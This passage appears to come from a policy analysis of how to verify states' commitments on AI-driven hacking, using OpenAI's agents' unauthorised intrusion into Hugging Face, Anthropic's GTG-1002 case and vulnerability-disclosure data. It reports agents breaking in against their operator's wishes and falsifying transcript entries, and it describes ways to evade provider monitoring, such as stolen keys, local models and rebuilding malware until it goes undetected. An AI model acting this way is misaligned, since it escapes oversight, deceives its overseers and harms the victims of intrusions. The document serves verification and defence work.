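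Other victims depended even more on OpenAI for information. By 28 July the company had found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and it was still notifying the services' owners. Some owners may not have known their services were involved until OpenAI told them. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents might never become public (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

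### The outside investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice over gaps in the data.

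OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about the agents and the test, one of which OpenAI had added. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation, and they did not check its technical report. No independent party has therefore confirmed most of OpenAI's account of what it knew and when.

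OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers marked redactions in the text, such as one about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

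Wijk and colleagues tested how complete their data was by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one among about 1,300 transcripts. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel. Inspectors in other settings could use the same method if they had two sets of records that are hard to edit in the same way. Here OpenAI had supplied both sets, so the check could not have revealed anything missing from both.

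The records were also imperfect. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

During the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much larger set, and Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of events "shifted greatly" (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If the researchers had stopped after the second visit, they would have published a substantially different account, even if OpenAI had chosen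 the first transcripts in good faith.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting independent researchers, but object that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Cotra also said that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. Under OpenAI's terms, the researchers still published facts that reflected badly on the company, including the number of agents that had joined the attack. The restrictions on dates and questions did more damage, because they kept outsiders from examining the company's own failures to act.

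Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed another gap: OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents. The outside researchers described the instructions in general terms, saying that agents were to use only a specified flaw in each test target. Anyone checking a government's promise would likewise need to see the agents' orders themselves rather than the government's general description of them.

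American authorities can try to compel OpenAI to disclose what it did not volunteer. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and sent the company 16 questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing that month. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal records that the three researchers never saw.

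### If the operator had been a state

Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought it would have caused an international crisis. The evidence would have been much thinner then, especially if the operator had been an intelligence agency with strong reasons to stay silent.

If an agency had lost control of its agents in the same way, Hugging Face would still have had evidence from its own records, the logs from the outside sandbox and a storage account. Police could have asked hosting companies who had paid for which services. This might have been enough to identify the agency, particularly if its agents had also left a server name behind. But the agency could have emptied the storage account as soon as it discovered the problem, and investigators would have had to consider whether someone had planted the server name to frame the agency.

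They would have had much more trouble finding out what happened inside the agency. They could not have read its agents' instructions or reasoning, and would not have known whether anyone was watching the agents or had ignored a warning. An agent that breaks in against its operator's wishes can leave the same traces as one following orders. If the agency eventually said that a test had gone wrong, its rivals would have no way to tell whether this was true, because an agency that had ordered the attack could say the same thing.

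A denial would also have been weak evidence. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents were responsible, an honest employee would probably have said no. Innocent governments deny involvement, as do governments that have not yet discovered what their agents did and, usually, those that know they are guilty. Because the likelihood ratio is close to 1, a denial should barely change anyone's opinion, even if the official is obviously sincere.

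Negotiators of a supervision restraint would also have to decide whether accidents count as breaches. The intrusion was autonomous, so a state in OpenAI's position would have broken its promise without intending to. Negotiators could also require states to report accidents promptly, but a state can report only accidents it has noticed, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice this one.

OpenAI went public the day after the evidence matched, though it might not have been able to hide its involvement for long, because Hugging Face already had the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Within four months, OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and at least two lawsuits. A government that had made the same mistake could expect sanctions or retaliation if it admitted it, and no foreign court could force it to hand over its logs if it didn't.

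## What can AI developers see of a state's operations?

When an AI agent runs on a hosted model, every step passes through the provider's servers. The agent framework sends the model its instructions and the result of its last action, and the model sends back the next action. A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore hold a nearly complete record of an intrusion, including instructions that the victim never sees. A state that meant to break its commitments could avoid leaving this record with a provider by running a model on its own machines.

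### What a provider records

Opening an account normally requires an email address or phone number and, for paid use, a payment method. Each request gives the provider a network address, a time, the prompt, the model's answer and any tool calls. The software that runs the tools also sends each result back to the model, so the provider can check whether a stolen password worked.

Account details can connect a user to evidence held elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of two hacking groups tracked by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. The email address for at least one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

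Prompts can show an AI developer what a person decided. Suppose an agent finds three sets of credentials, and its operator tells it to use the second and stay away from the payroll server. The victim sees a pause and then a login, but the developer has the order and knows how long the operator took to give it. If an approval arrives one second after a ten-page summary, probably nobody read the summary.

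Even so, the provider often has to infer what people did. An operator may approve a step by clicking a button in the framework, which runs on the operator's own machine. The provider receives only the framework's next request, and a script could send the same one. The provider also can't tell whether someone was watching the agent and chose not to intervene.

How long these records last depends on the product and the contract. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for software developers let it keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse, while Anthropic could keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years. If a victim discovers an intrusion after six months, the provider may therefore have little left except account and billing records, unless its systems flagged the activity at the time.

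### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

The best-known case of a developer reconstructing a suspected state operation is the campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated checks flagged suspicious use of Claude, and staff began to investigate. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, described the detection under oath in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The checks included classifiers, which sort activity by how suspicious it looks, and YARA rules, which search for known patterns. Anthropic found the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity.

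The operators had made this difficult by spreading the work across many accounts, so that each handled small tasks that looked harmless. They also told Claude that they were testing security for legitimate companies, and routed their traffic through a network that hid where it came from. Anthropic needed another ten days to map the operation, which had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful.

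Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives two examples of how long Claude and its operators spent on their parts of an operation. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.

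People also chose the targets and authorised the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network. Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

A verifier of a supervision restraint would need this information, and no victim could have supplied it. It shows that people supervised GTG-1002, but Anthropic left unclear whether they did so closely enough to satisfy a strict rule. Anthropic writes in one passage that people authorised the use of stolen credentials in general, and in another that they reviewed the credentials but authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems".

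The exploitation example has a similar problem, because Claude tested its exploit and received a response before anyone approved the attack. If the test ran against the real target, as the description suggests, Claude had already used the flaw before a person gave permission. A rule requiring approval "before exploitation" would have to specify whether such a test counts as exploitation.

### What the 80% to 90% estimate means

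Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. It based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation.

It is also unclear what the percentage is a share of. Anthropic gave the human share as 10% to 20% of "total effort". In his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham applied the estimate once to work that had previously required people and once to the campaign's tasks. These measures can differ considerably. By time alone, people's share in the two examples could be from about 1% to 14%.

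None of the measures seems to include the work of building the attack framework. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built it and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

Which decisions people make matters more to a verifier than what percentage they make. People who make 1% of the decisions may still be firmly in charge if they choose when to break in and what to steal. An operator who types half the commands but lets the agent pick the victims has given up much more control.

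### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which defenders can look for in their own systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for going public but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had failed. Murray (2025) reported in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many in the industry found the role of AI unclear.

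Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and ended its report by urging security teams to use more of it, so it stood to gain from the story. But it also admitted that spies had used its product against government agencies for up to two weeks before it noticed, so the missing evidence is a better reason for doubt than the possible motive.

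OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, which weakens an objection that Dan Tentler, a security specialist, had made less than a year earlier. He told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The break-in shows what models can do in 2026, but not what people and Claude each did in September 2025.

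Anthropic's November report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving reasons, and China's foreign ministry responded that the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Klein and Graham later gave some reasons for the attribution. They said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The operators also worked from about nine to six, took lunch breaks and stopped for weekends and a Chinese holiday.

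The working hours are weak evidence, because Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share China's time zone and anyone can fake a schedule. The holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat, but a private company in China would take the day off too. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence of a link to the state, but outsiders could not assess it because neither man gave details, and Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose everything.

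Klein also said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. Graham said under oath that it had shared them with other AI developers. The oath makes a deliberate lie less likely, but it doesn't give outsiders any evidence they can check.

Later publications added detail but little independent support. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who all work at Anthropic, wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and had used 30 known attack techniques. MITRE, an American research organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, now lists the campaign and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" actor. But MITRE's entry relies on one source for every technique, and the details match Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent confirmation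 of Anthropic's account.

### The threat reports of 2026

Developers gave outsiders more to check in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for several operations. One was GTG-20006, a Russian espionage campaign against Ukrainian and European governments, drone makers and others. Its operators took over hotels' guest Wi-Fi systems and sent malware to guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Outsiders can therefore compare the two companies' accounts of the method, although Microsoft's does not confirm what the operators told Claude.

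The campaign also shows a problem for a restraint that requires human supervision. A person made each targeting decision, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage without human involvement. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. A verifier would call the campaign as a whole supervised, but might find that some of the thefts were autonomous if each were judged separately.

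Even detailed records may not establish a state's role. Anthropic traced another espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese-speaking operators who were probably in the city of Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Thirteen of the group's agents gathered public material, including from American military websites, on subjects that fit Chinese intelligence priorities. But the operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. They could have been working for a ministry or a contractor, or building a portfolio to show employers.

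A provider can sometimes read what look like a state's internal documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish the text.

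OpenAI then found social media posts with a hashtag mentioned in the report. The campaign was propaganda rather than an intrusion, and it had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of it only because someone used ChatGPT to improve the report's writing. An intelligence service with stricter rules about outside software would not have exposed its campaign this way.

Developers' statistics cover only the misuse that the companies caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, chosen because their records were detailed enough to classify. The share of users rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. These figures provide no basis for estimating how many state operations Anthropic missed.

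### What escapes the developers

How much a developer can see depends mainly on choices that the state makes before an operation begins.

| How the state runs its agents | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|
| Hosted model, through the state's own account | Prompts, tool calls, times and account details |
| Hosted model, through a stolen access key | The same activity, under the name of the key's owner |
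| Models from several providers | Only the part that used its own model |
| Hosted model, under a zero-retention contract | Requests as they pass through, but little or no text afterwards |
| Hosted model, through another company's cloud | Possibly nothing, since the cloud company may hold the records |
| Model installed on a classified network | Normally nothing that it could publish |
| Open-weight model or the state's own, on the state's machines | Nothing |

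Stolen keys are already common. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from its customers. Their software rotated the keys so the traffic blended in with the owners' legitimate use. A state could do the same, and an investigator who looked only at the account would suspect an innocent company.

Attackers also divide work between models. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to work on phishing automation they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI could see the preparations but not the attack. Providers can sometimes link activity across models. OpenAI, for example, confirmed that one actor it had banned was the same one Anthropic had recently flagged. That confirmation came in October 2025, a month before the GTG-1002 report,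 so it does not corroborate that campaign. Providers cannot make these links if one of them will not cooperate or if part of the work runs on a local model.

Local models leave the largest gap in what developers can see. The user who wanted help against Takaichi also described government propaganda teams that ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. The exploit_agent framework also used some local models.

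This makes it puzzling that a Chinese state group would have used Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have built something in-house, and suspected that the group wanted Washington to notice. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a simpler explanation, that the operators used an American model because American models were the best available. If he is right, then as other models improve, spies will have less reason to use American ones and risk being watched. Graham also warned that attacks from advanced Chinese models would be much harder to detect.

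A zero-retention contract is an ordinary commercial arrangement in which the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want one. Automated checks can still examine requests as they arrive, but if they miss something, investigators have no stored text to review.

When a model runs on a classified network, its developer depends on the customer for any records of how it is used. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced models for American national-security agencies to use in classified environments. The agencies may keep excellent logs of what the models do there, but those logs belong to the government whose compliance is being verified.

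Because of these gaps, a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state breaks its promise once. There is a 20% chance that it used a foreign company's hosted model, a 50% chance that the company would then notice, and an 80% chance that the company would publish what it found. Outsiders would then have an 8% chance of hearing about the breach. If companies never raised false alarms, silence would raise a rival's confidence in compliance from 50% to only 52%.

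### Would a company report its own government?

States may well prefer AI companies from their own country, which are easier to trust with secrets. These companies would then be best placed to see their government's operations, but they would also have the most to lose by reporting them.

American developers have been open about their loyalties. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the United States must keep its lead over China, and asked for stronger channels between AI companies and the American government. He also listed American agencies among Anthropic's customers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) presents the company's work as building "democratic AI" and stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". The report is careful in places. OpenAI acknowledges, for example, that it could not establish which institution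 one group of users worked for. But officials in Beijing would hardly expect OpenAI to expose an operation by the US National Security Agency.

The choice of published cases gives rivals little reason to reconsider. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and none came from the United States. There might be an innocent explanation, such as that American agencies don't run operations of this kind on Claude. Anthropic might also have missed them, or a contract might have allowed them. A rival cannot tell which explanation is right.

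Employees of AI developers would take serious personal risks by disclosing a state's operations. An American with a security clearance could go to prison for revealing a classified one. Other governments would therefore doubt that silence from an American developer meant it had nothing to report. American officials would have similar doubts about silence from DeepSeek or Alibaba, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret.

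Companies occasionally expose operations linked to their own country or its allies. In 2022, Meta removed a network of fake accounts and publicly linked it to people associated with the US military. In 2021, Google researchers exposed a hacking campaign without saying who was responsible. MIT Technology Review reported that a Western government was running it against terrorists. However, neither company was reporting on work it had done under a secret government contract.

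If an American company had a 50% chance of noticing a breach by its own government and a 5% chance of publishing what it noticed, outsiders would have a 2.5% chance of hearing about the breach, even if the operation was certain to run on that company's model. If the company published nothing, a rival that had thought compliance and breach equally likely would then put the chance of compliance at only about 51%. But a rival should take a published accusation very seriously, because a company has so many reasons not to accuse its own government.

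### Making the records credible

The easiest improvement is for developers to publish indicators of an attack, such as the network addresses and malware the attacker used. Victims can then search their own systems and confirm that the intrusion happened. Customers lose little privacy, although some addresses may belong to innocent people whose devices the attacker hijacked. The main drawback is that attackers learn what investigators have found. Victims also cannot use indicators to confirm that a person approved an exploit, because the approval never reached their systems.

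To check the disputed percentage, someone outside the company would have to read the logs. Independent reviewers could have taken a random sample of Claude's actions in GTG-1002, counted how many followed an instruction from a person, and published a new percentage along with their method. OpenAI admitted three outside researchers after the Hugging Face intrusion, which shows that a company can allow this kind of access, though OpenAI set the limits.

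Reviewers of a developer's logs would see much of other people's information. In GTG-1002, Claude extracted password hashes and account details from victims' databases, so the logs probably contain some of the stolen data. Where an attacker used a stolen key, the logs would also include the ordinary activity of the key's owner. The developer could limit this exposure by letting reviewers read the logs on its premises and publish only answers to agreed questions, such as whether a person had approved each theft. A rival state would still want a say in choosing the reviewers. The developer's government might refuse, because the logs could reveal how the developer detects foreign spies.

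Reviewers would also need to know that nobody had edited the logs before the review. A company could run each day's logs through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and deposit the string with an outside body. If the company later produced the logs, the outside body could repeat the calculation, and even one changed word would give a different string. The deposit would reveal almost nothing about customers. But it would not prove that the logs were complete when they were hashed, and it would be useless once the company had deleted them.

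The risk to privacy becomes serious when providers keep logs. If a provider stored every prompt for years in case a state's promise came into question, it would hold confidential work by lawyers, journalists and doctors, which courts could order it to hand over and thieves might try to steal. It could keep only the logs of accounts that its systems had flagged, but would then lose the evidence whenever a victim was the first to discover an attack. It could instead delete the text and keep the times and sizes of requests, which would show that an agent had run all night without a pause but not what its operator had told it to do.

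## Could anyone tell that a state had withheld a vulnerability?

Outsiders sometimes learn that a state kept a software flaw secret, but usually years later, through a leak or an official admission. When a ministry runs its own AI and never uses the flaws it finds, neither victims nor developers have any evidence of them. A rival checking a promise to disclose has to rely on leaks and on what governments publish about their decisions.

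### What governments publish

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. An agency that learns of one submits it for review, and a board drawn from defence, intelligence and civilian departments weighs the benefit of repairing it against the benefit of using it. The policy favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board reconsiders withheld flaws every year.

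The public learns very little about which vulnerabilities the US government withholds. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Twenty-nine were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years. The government had presumably withheld those ten at first, so the appendix is a rare official admission of withholding, although it doesn't identify them. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 had been patched.

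Congress receives a classified report that covers how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they excluded, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023 were nearly all the government had or a small part. Loopholes in the process also let agencies withhold some flaws without a review.

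China's 2021 rules mainly govern what companies must tell the state. Makers of network products must report a newly discovered flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules forbid anyone to pass unpublished flaws to organisations abroad, except to the product's maker. They do not require China's intelligence services to disclose anything, and China publishes no count of the flaws its agencies have kept. The government can also collect many flaws from companies, and a promise to disclose what its own AI finds would not cover those.

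*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing conflict between offensive and defensive interests as the United States and China both learn to find flaws with AI. Michael Daniel, who used to oversee the American disclosure process at the White House, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change to handle the many more flaws he expects. A committee that can debate a few dozen flaws a year could not give thousands the same attention.

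In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to find and rank flaws and coordinate their repair, according to SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?*. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' views that the government had promised too much, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle's records could eventually show how fast the government passes on the flaws that reach it, but they would not include a flaw that an intelligence agency found on its own and never submitted.

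### How secret flaws come to light

A state that attacks with a zero-day risks exposing it, because the victim or a security company may work out how the intruder got in. Otto reported that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. In each case, somebody exploited a flaw instead of reporting it. But criminals use zero-days too, and the increase might reflect faster discovery or better detection rather than more withholding by states.

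Even if investigators attributed one of these attacks to a state, they would not know how long the state had known about the flaw. If the state's promise covered only AI discoveries, they would also need to show that its AI had found the flaw. The state could answer that a contractor had sold it the flaw or that an employee had found it by hand.

Attacks may expose fewer secret flaws than one would expect. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) asked people who develop exploits for sale how their exploits had stopped working or become known. None thought a customer's use had exposed one. Usually, programmers had rewritten the code and removed the flaw without realising it was there. The exploit developers did not know how customers used their exploits, so they may have been wrong about some. Still, a state could withhold a flaw for years until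 a routine update removed it, after which no outsider would have any reason to look for it.

Leaks provide much better evidence. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly withheld for more than five years. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue, and in May the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread through unpatched computers. The leak gave outsiders working code to examine, but leaks are unpredictable, and whoever publishes the files chooses which ones to release.

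Independent rediscovery can also make a withheld vulnerability public, but usually without exposing the state that withheld it. A researcher finds the flaw, the maker repairs it, and neither learns that an intelligence agency already knew about it. Only someone who could see both the public report and the agency's list of withheld vulnerabilities would notice the match.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

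A private group of exploit developers, whom Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and they checked whether outsiders had since published the underlying flaws. They assumed that the owner of a stockpile would regularly discard flaws that had become public. The median loss was 5.76% of the stockpile with yearly clear-outs and 0.87% with clear-outs every 90 days. Over all 14 years taken together, the loss was about 40%.

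Ablon and Bogart also estimated that the flaws that exploits rely on stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. No type of flaw reliably stayed secret longer than the others.

If the risk of discovery is constant, as the researchers' model assumes, an average life of 6.9 years means that outsiders find about 13% of flaws in the first year, rather than 5.76%. One reason for the difference is that the lifetime estimate used only 127 of the exploits and left out, for example, flaws that had disappeared when code was rewritten. On either figure, a state could expect to keep most of its flaws secret for several years.

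*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records of mostly high-severity flaws that people had reported to the makers of four software products. It counted how many of these flaws had a second report from a different party.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
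| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has fixed it. Makers also keep incomplete records. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one.

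The two studies differ partly because they looked at different groups of people. Researchers who report flaws often search the same popular products with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for other kinds of flaws and use other techniques. A spy agency's stockpile is probably more like BUSBY's than like Chrome's list of bug reports. Neither study could count the flaws that two spy agencies had both found and kept secret.

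In the first version of their paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure depended on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was using, which outsiders could not check, and the October revision dropped the calculation. In a footnote, Herr and colleagues noted that others had already found one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, but they warned against treating that 20% as a general rate because nobody knew what share of the NSA's stockpile had leaked.

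### What AI changes

Both studies are now out of date because many AI systems have begun to search for flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026. With many more searches under way, two parties should find the same flaw more often, especially if they use similar models.

Laboratory tests partly support this. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three other models could find six flaws linked to Mythos, the cybersecurity model that Anthropic released in April 2026. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the right flaw in five of its 18 attempts, which covered three of the six flaws and cost about $61 in total. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so repeating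 the test would probably produce more matches.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models less advanced than the best could rediscover flaws that AI had already found in real software. They recovered most of the flaws, but only over several runs. Four passes with the same model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one pass, and spreading the passes across different models worked better still, because each model missed different flaws. *HoF-Bench* gave the models the files that contained the flaws, whereas a real searcher would first have to find those files in a much larger program.

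Software maintainers are in the best position to measure how often different parties find the same flaw outside the laboratory. *MobileCybench* (2026) reports 23 previously unreported flaws, found while building a test for AI agents, and says maintainers confirmed 12 of them. It counts a flaw as confirmed even when the maintainer replied that somebody else had already reported it, and it does not claim to be the first report of any of the 12. Maintainers' private correspondence contains records of such duplicates, and a survey of it could update the 2017 figures, at least for flaws that people report.

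If rediscovery has become much more common, a state has less to gain from withholding flaws. Of 100 withheld flaws, 75 would still be secret after five years at the old rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, but only eight would be at a hypothetical rate of 40%. Outsiders would be no better at catching the state, though, because they could not tell which of the 92 published flaws it had already known about. A state with a stronger model than anyone else's might also find flaws that nobody else can, and it would most want to keep those secret.

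### Delays in China's vulnerability database

The company Recorded Future tried to infer a state's secret handling of flaws from public data alone. Its November 2017 paper, *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, compared the American and Chinese national databases of known flaws. An office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, runs the Chinese database. That database was usually faster, listing flaws an average of 13 days after they became public, compared with 33 days for the American one.

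Among 17,940 flaws that both databases had listed over two years, Recorded Future's analysts picked out 268 exceptions, which the American database had listed within six days and the Chinese one only after more than four weeks. About 43% of these were high-severity, compared with a third of all flaws, and the analysts put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.016%. In one case the Chinese database took 57 days to list a flaw in Microsoft Office while a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably evaluating dangerous flaws for use in intelligence operations before publishing them.

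The 43% is weaker evidence than it appears. The American database processes severe flaws first, so a sample of flaws it listed quickly will contain a high share of severe ones regardless of what the Chinese database does. A fairer comparison would have been with all the flaws the American database listed within six days. The analysts also found that the Chinese database took three days longer to list high-severity flaws than others. That finding does not depend on how they chose the sample, but a three-day delay could have many causes.

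The study's comparison group raises another doubt. The American database was first to list 31 of 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese hacking groups, and 11 of 13 exploited by the Equation Group, which researchers associate with the NSA. Perhaps American staff simply list flaws faster when attackers are using them.

More importantly, every flaw in the study was already public. The Chinese database published late what software makers and foreign readers already knew. The delays may have left Chinese users exposed for longer, but they are not evidence that the ministry was withholding any zero-days.

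More suspiciously, the database's operators changed the exceptions' publication dates a few months later. According to Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, by February 2018 they had backdated 267 of the 268 exceptions by an average of 57 days. They had also changed 72 of 75 newer exceptions, but none of the ordinary entries in a sample. The analysts saw "no other logical explanation" than an attempt to hide the ministry's evaluation process.

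Officials might also have erased delays that were really caused by slow work, out of embarrassment that a foreign company had just accused them of helping spies. The selective changes are strong evidence of a cover-up but weaker evidence of what the officials were covering up. Recorded Future could prove the changes because its analysts had saved pictures of the original pages. A verifier who relied on a state's public records would also need to keep dated copies.

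### A statistical test with invented figures

Suppose that a state promises to disclose the flaws its AI finds, and publishes 300 of them, of which 15 are severe. Independent researchers working on similar software rate 15% of their finds as severe, which would predict 45. If every flaw had the same 15% chance of being severe, independently of the rest, the standard deviation (a measure of how much the number would vary by luck) would be

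√(300 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 6.2.

The state is 30 severe flaws short, nearly five standard deviations. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

If the state had found the usual mix of flaws and withheld only severe ones, it would be hiding about 35 rather than 30. The 285 minor flaws would be 85% of the total, so the state would have found about 335 flaws, of which about 50 should be severe.

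But the calculation rules out only luck, not other innocent explanations. The state may have searched simpler or better-tested software. It may have reported severe flaws to the software's makers but not yet made them public because the makers are still repairing them. Independent researchers may skip minor flaws because companies pay more for severe ones, which would make 15% too high a benchmark.

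How people search also affects which flaws they find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the types of flaw that people discover. Half of the flaws found with AI let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, according to Markovic. A benchmark based on researchers who work by hand could therefore be badly wrong for a state that uses AI, making the state look either better or worse than it is.

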